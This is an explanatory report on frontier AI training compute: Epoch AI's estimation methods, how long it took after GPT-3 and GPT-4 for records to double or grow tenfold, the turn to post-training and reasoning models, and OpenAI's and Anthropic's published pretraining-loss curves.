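Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates compute preferably from the numbers of parameters and tokens, using the usual approximation. If the developer has not published those numbers, it uses the chips and the length of the run instead. Large runs typically reach a utilisation of 30 to 50 percent.

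A third method estimates compute from test scores. For each test, the researchers fit a curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. They then read off how much compute the new model's score would normally require, and take the median across all the tests. Epoch AI checked the method on models whose compute was known, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method tends to overestimate compute for developers with unusually good training techniques, because better techniques raise scores without using more compute.

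Epoch AI sorts its compute estimates into three classes by certainty, with 90 percent ranges that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. It uses GPT-4 as an example of the least certain class, because the hardware and the length of the run are known only from second-hand reports. A factor of 31 would put GPT-4's compute anywhere from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low end is only about twice GPT-3's compute and well below PaLM's, which is hard to believe, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller.

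### Twice and ten times GPT-4's compute

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and six later models. For GPT-4, the 2-times threshold is 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the 10-times threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Months after GPT-4 | Compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 | Main basis of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 2.1 | 1 | reported hardware and duration |
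| Gemini Ultra | Google | 6 December 2023 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 2.4 | hardware and test scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 23 July 2024 | 16.3 | 3.8 | 1.8 | parameters and tokens |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 23.1 | 46 | 22 | hardware, duration and company statements |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February 2025 | 23.4 | 6.4 | 3.0 | test scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | 26.3 | 15 | 7 | comparison with similar models |
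| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 27.8 | about 50 | 24 | Grok 3 and an assumed increase |

Gemini Ultra's estimated compute is just over the threshold of twice GPT-4's. If both estimates belong in the most certain class, with a 90 percent range of a factor of 3, and their errors are independent, there is about a 57 percent chance that Gemini Ultra had at least twice GPT-4's compute. If it did not, the next candidate is Grok 3, which would make the wait 23 months instead of 8.7.

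Gemini Ultra was also the first to pass a threshold of 1.5, by a slightly larger margin. Llama 3.1 405B was the first to pass it on firm evidence about its own compute, after 16.3 months. Meta published the model's size, and the estimated compute implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

The evidence for how long a tenfold increase in compute took is better. Grok 3 used an estimated 22 times GPT-4's compute, and the same assumptions about errors give it about an 80 percent chance of having passed the tenfold threshold. GPT-4.5 may also have passed it, but OpenAI announced that model ten days after Grok 3.

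Rahman and colleagues calculated in April 2024 that the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP, just under five times GPT-4's compute, during 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Grok 3 was the first model to pass that level, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and it was released about seven weeks after the end of 2024. Grok 3 was still early for its size, because a record growing fourfold a year from Gemini Ultra's compute would not have matched it until July 2025.

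Epoch AI now puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, the time needed for a 22-fold increase is:

12 × ln(22) / ln(5) ≈ 23 months

That is exactly how long Grok 3 took, but the agreement is weak evidence for the trend, which is based partly on GPT-4 and Grok 3. A wait can exceed what the trend suggests without any slowdown. Fivefold annual growth implies a doubling every five months and a tenfold increase every 17 if growth is smooth, but the record rose in a few large steps, so a threshold just above one step was not crossed until the next.

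### GPT-4.5 and the turn to smaller models

After GPT-4, the models trained with the most compute were often not the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing fivefold a year.

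Prices suggest that many of these models were also smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 when it launched, and by early 2025 it charged $2.50 for GPT-4o, which was a better model. Cheaper chips, better software and lower profit margins must account for part of that, but a twelvefold drop in two years is hard to explain unless GPT-4o also does less computation per token.

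Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-4.5 a "giant, expensive model". It cost $75 per million input tokens, 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and $150 per million output tokens, 15 times as much. Reviewers mostly saw it as a modest improvement. In April 2025, less than seven weeks after the launch, OpenAI said it would withdraw the model from its service for software developers, and it did in July. GPT-4.5 stayed available to some ChatGPT subscribers until June 2026.

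The estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, only 1.7 times the estimate for GPT-4o, is probably too low. If GPT-4.5 used even 15 times as many parameters per token as GPT-4o, as the prices might suggest, it would have been trained on only about a ninth as many tokens, which makes little sense for OpenAI's most ambitious model. Costs also point to a higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million, or roughly $100 million per 10²⁶ FLOP. In the comparison with GPT-5, Epoch AI uses about $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's main training, which at Grok 4's rate would buy about ten times GPT-4's compute. In a note to the same article, Epoch AI expects the cost to be only slightly below Grok 4's, which would mean closer to 20 times GPT-4's compute.

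Grok 4 was similarly disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI had trained it on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. One suspected reason is that other developers had better training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that developers want to get the method right in smaller experiments before they pay for a long run. This fits OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

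### Compute moves to reinforcement learning and run time

Developers train modern language models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. This stage used nearly all of the compute for GPT-3 and its early successors. In the second, post-training, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely.

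Epoch AI says that until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, then made post-training so much more productive that developers could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. These are rough figures based on limited data, and the saving varies between tests.

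At those prices, a developer in late 2024 had little reason to set a record for pretraining. It was quicker to improve post-training on a smaller model, because experiments on a large one take longer and cost more. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI made GPT-5 by improving the post-training of a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

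This shift could not last long. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute, it matches pretraining after eight months, and further growth then takes as much compute as a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

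Reasoning models also use much more computation when they run, because they write many tokens before they answer. Making a model write ten times as many tokens increases the computation about as much as making it ten times larger. A developer that plans to let a model think at length has another reason to keep it small.

These changes make records harder to find and to define. Epoch AI does not use test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because the scores partly reflect computation at run time. It also counts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as the same model as DeepSeek-V3, from which it was made, so a large amount of reinforcement learning may not appear as a new entry. If a developer uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the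 larger one.

GPT-4 was at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into a single score, for about a year. The longest lead since then, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The waits for better models, as opposed to larger ones, have become much shorter since GPT-4.

### Did models grow again in 2026?

Outsiders have little direct evidence of how long the waits have been since GPT-4. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, though the model was fourteen months old. It used only about 10 percent more compute than Grok 3's.

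A lack of chips can't explain the absence of a successor with twice Grok 3's compute. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated in December 2025 how much training the largest site could do in a month. At that rate, a run with twice Grok 3's compute, or about 44 times GPT-4's, would take a little over two months. The largest known data centre in 2026 had computing power equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s and could have finished the run in about four weeks at Grok 4's efficiency. Both calculations assume that a developer would give a whole site to one run, which would be hard for a company that also has to serve customers and run experiments.

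Several developers had that much computing capacity or were close to it, so at least one of them quite likely passed the threshold without publishing a figure. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, or 10 under more cautious assumptions and 80 under more ambitious ones. But these projections cover only announced models whose compute somebody can estimate, and such models have become rarer among the leading developers.

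Developers' announcements contain only hints about model size. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it wrote that larger models are often slower to serve but that this one generated tokens as quickly as GPT-5.4. That implies GPT-5.5 is larger, but OpenAI didn't give its size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and large-scale work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is consistent with either a larger training run or a better-designed one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, and some observers concluded that it was about five times as large. Price is weak evidence of size, since a company with the best model can charge more for it.

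Chips may have limited the size of models for a different reason than they did after GPT-3. To run a model for millions of users, a company needs enough fast memory in each group of connected chips. Systems that could do this economically for models with several trillion parameters became available to most developers only in late 2025 or 2026, too late for GPT-4.5.

Developers that release their models' weights (the trained parameters, which anyone can then download) still usually publish the size, and the largest of these models have at least a trillion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web.

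Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but almost certainly used much less training compute than GPT-4. Only 32 billion of its parameters are active, so it would have needed about 110 trillion tokens to match GPT-4's estimated compute, seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. A trillion parameters in an open sparse model is therefore not evidence of a new compute record.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

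In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this measure to compare their models and agree on safety standards.

OpenAI measured how well each model, before any reinforcement learning, predicted text from the company's own code that it had kept out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better.

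overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a recent model that produced important new mathematics scored about 0.76. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token (the geometric mean, e to the power of minus the loss).

For METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and about six months at the later one.

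The order of the models supports the account of shrinking and regrowth. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 did 14 months later, as one would expect if GPT-4.5 was much larger than the models around it. OpenAI's other progress between 2023 and late 2025 would then have come almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

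None of this gives the size of any model. Loss depends on the quality of the text and the training method as well as on parameters and tokens, and OpenAI plotted it against release dates. Raschka would have liked to see it plotted against training compute, which would have come much closer to answering the question. A loss that falls seven times as fast doesn't mean that models are growing seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, each further increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so if compute grew steadily, the loss should fall more and more slowly. The sudden acceleration must come from much faster growth in compute, better data or methods, or a mixture of these.

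A developer could get a better base model without making it larger, just by training it on better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. The newer data reduced the compute needed for a given test performance by a factor of 12.0, and the newer designs by a factor of 3.7. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about two million times less than GPT-4, so the gains at full scale could be quite different.

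gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation for the break in the trend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and solved the problem in early 2026. It then applied two years of accumulated research at once, in a model code-named Spud, and had spare computing capacity for larger runs in the following months. In this account OpenAI's models did grow in 2026, but much of the acceleration was a one-off. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, only that it is the explanation others should have to beat. It fits the timing well, and it also fits the long flat stretch before 2026.

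The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the figures are not corrected for this change, the later models could look worse than they were, and part of the flat stretch would be an illusion. OpenAI also acknowledges that the set of test code is small. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph could be an artefact, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it.

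Anthropic's own pretraining loss curve, published on 4 December 2026, also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss therefore misses recent progress from reinforcement learning, as parameter counts do.

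### The waits after GPT-3 and GPT-4 compared

| Increase in training compute | After GPT-3 | After GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 16.4 months (Megatron-Turing NLG, probably) | 8.7 months (Gemini Ultra) |
| 2 times | 16.4 months (Megatron-Turing NLG) | 8.7 months (Gemini Ultra, uncertain) |
| 5 times | 22.2 months (PaLM) | 23.1 months (Grok 3) |
| 10 times | 33.5 months (GPT-4) | 23.1 months (Grok 3) |

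The table has eight entries but only five different waits, so a median of them would be misleading. A better set comes from measuring the time from each compute record to the first model with at least twice as much compute.

| Compute record | First model with at least twice the compute | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 16.4 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | PaLM | 5.8 |
| PaLM | GPT-4 | 11.3 |
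| GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra | 8.7 |
| Gemini Ultra | Grok 3 | 14.4 |
| Grok 3 | none known by September 2026 | more than 19 |

The median of these six waits is about 13 months. The unfinished wait after Grok 3 is already the longest, so its final length won't change the median. But six waits are too few to estimate the true median precisely. If they were independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the range from 8.7 to 16.4 months would have a 78 percent chance of containing the true median. A range with 97 percent confidence would run from 5.8 months to some unknown figure above 19.

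Even those ranges are too narrow, because the waits are not independent. Each record ends one wait and starts the next, so an error about one model changes two waits. If Gemini Ultra had less than twice GPT-4's compute, the waits of 8.7 and 14.4 months merge into one of 23.1, and the median rises from 13 months to 16.4.

Announcement dates cause the same problem. OpenAI's delay in announcing GPT-4 lengthened the wait for a tenfold increase after GPT-3 and shortened the one after GPT-4. If OpenAI had announced GPT-4 when it was finished, the wait after GPT-3 would have been 26 to 27 months and the wait after GPT-4 would have been longer, at about 30 months. But if GPT-3 is also dated by the end of its training, which Cottier puts at October 2019, the wait after GPT-3 is again the longer one, at about 34 months compared with at most about 30 after GPT-4.
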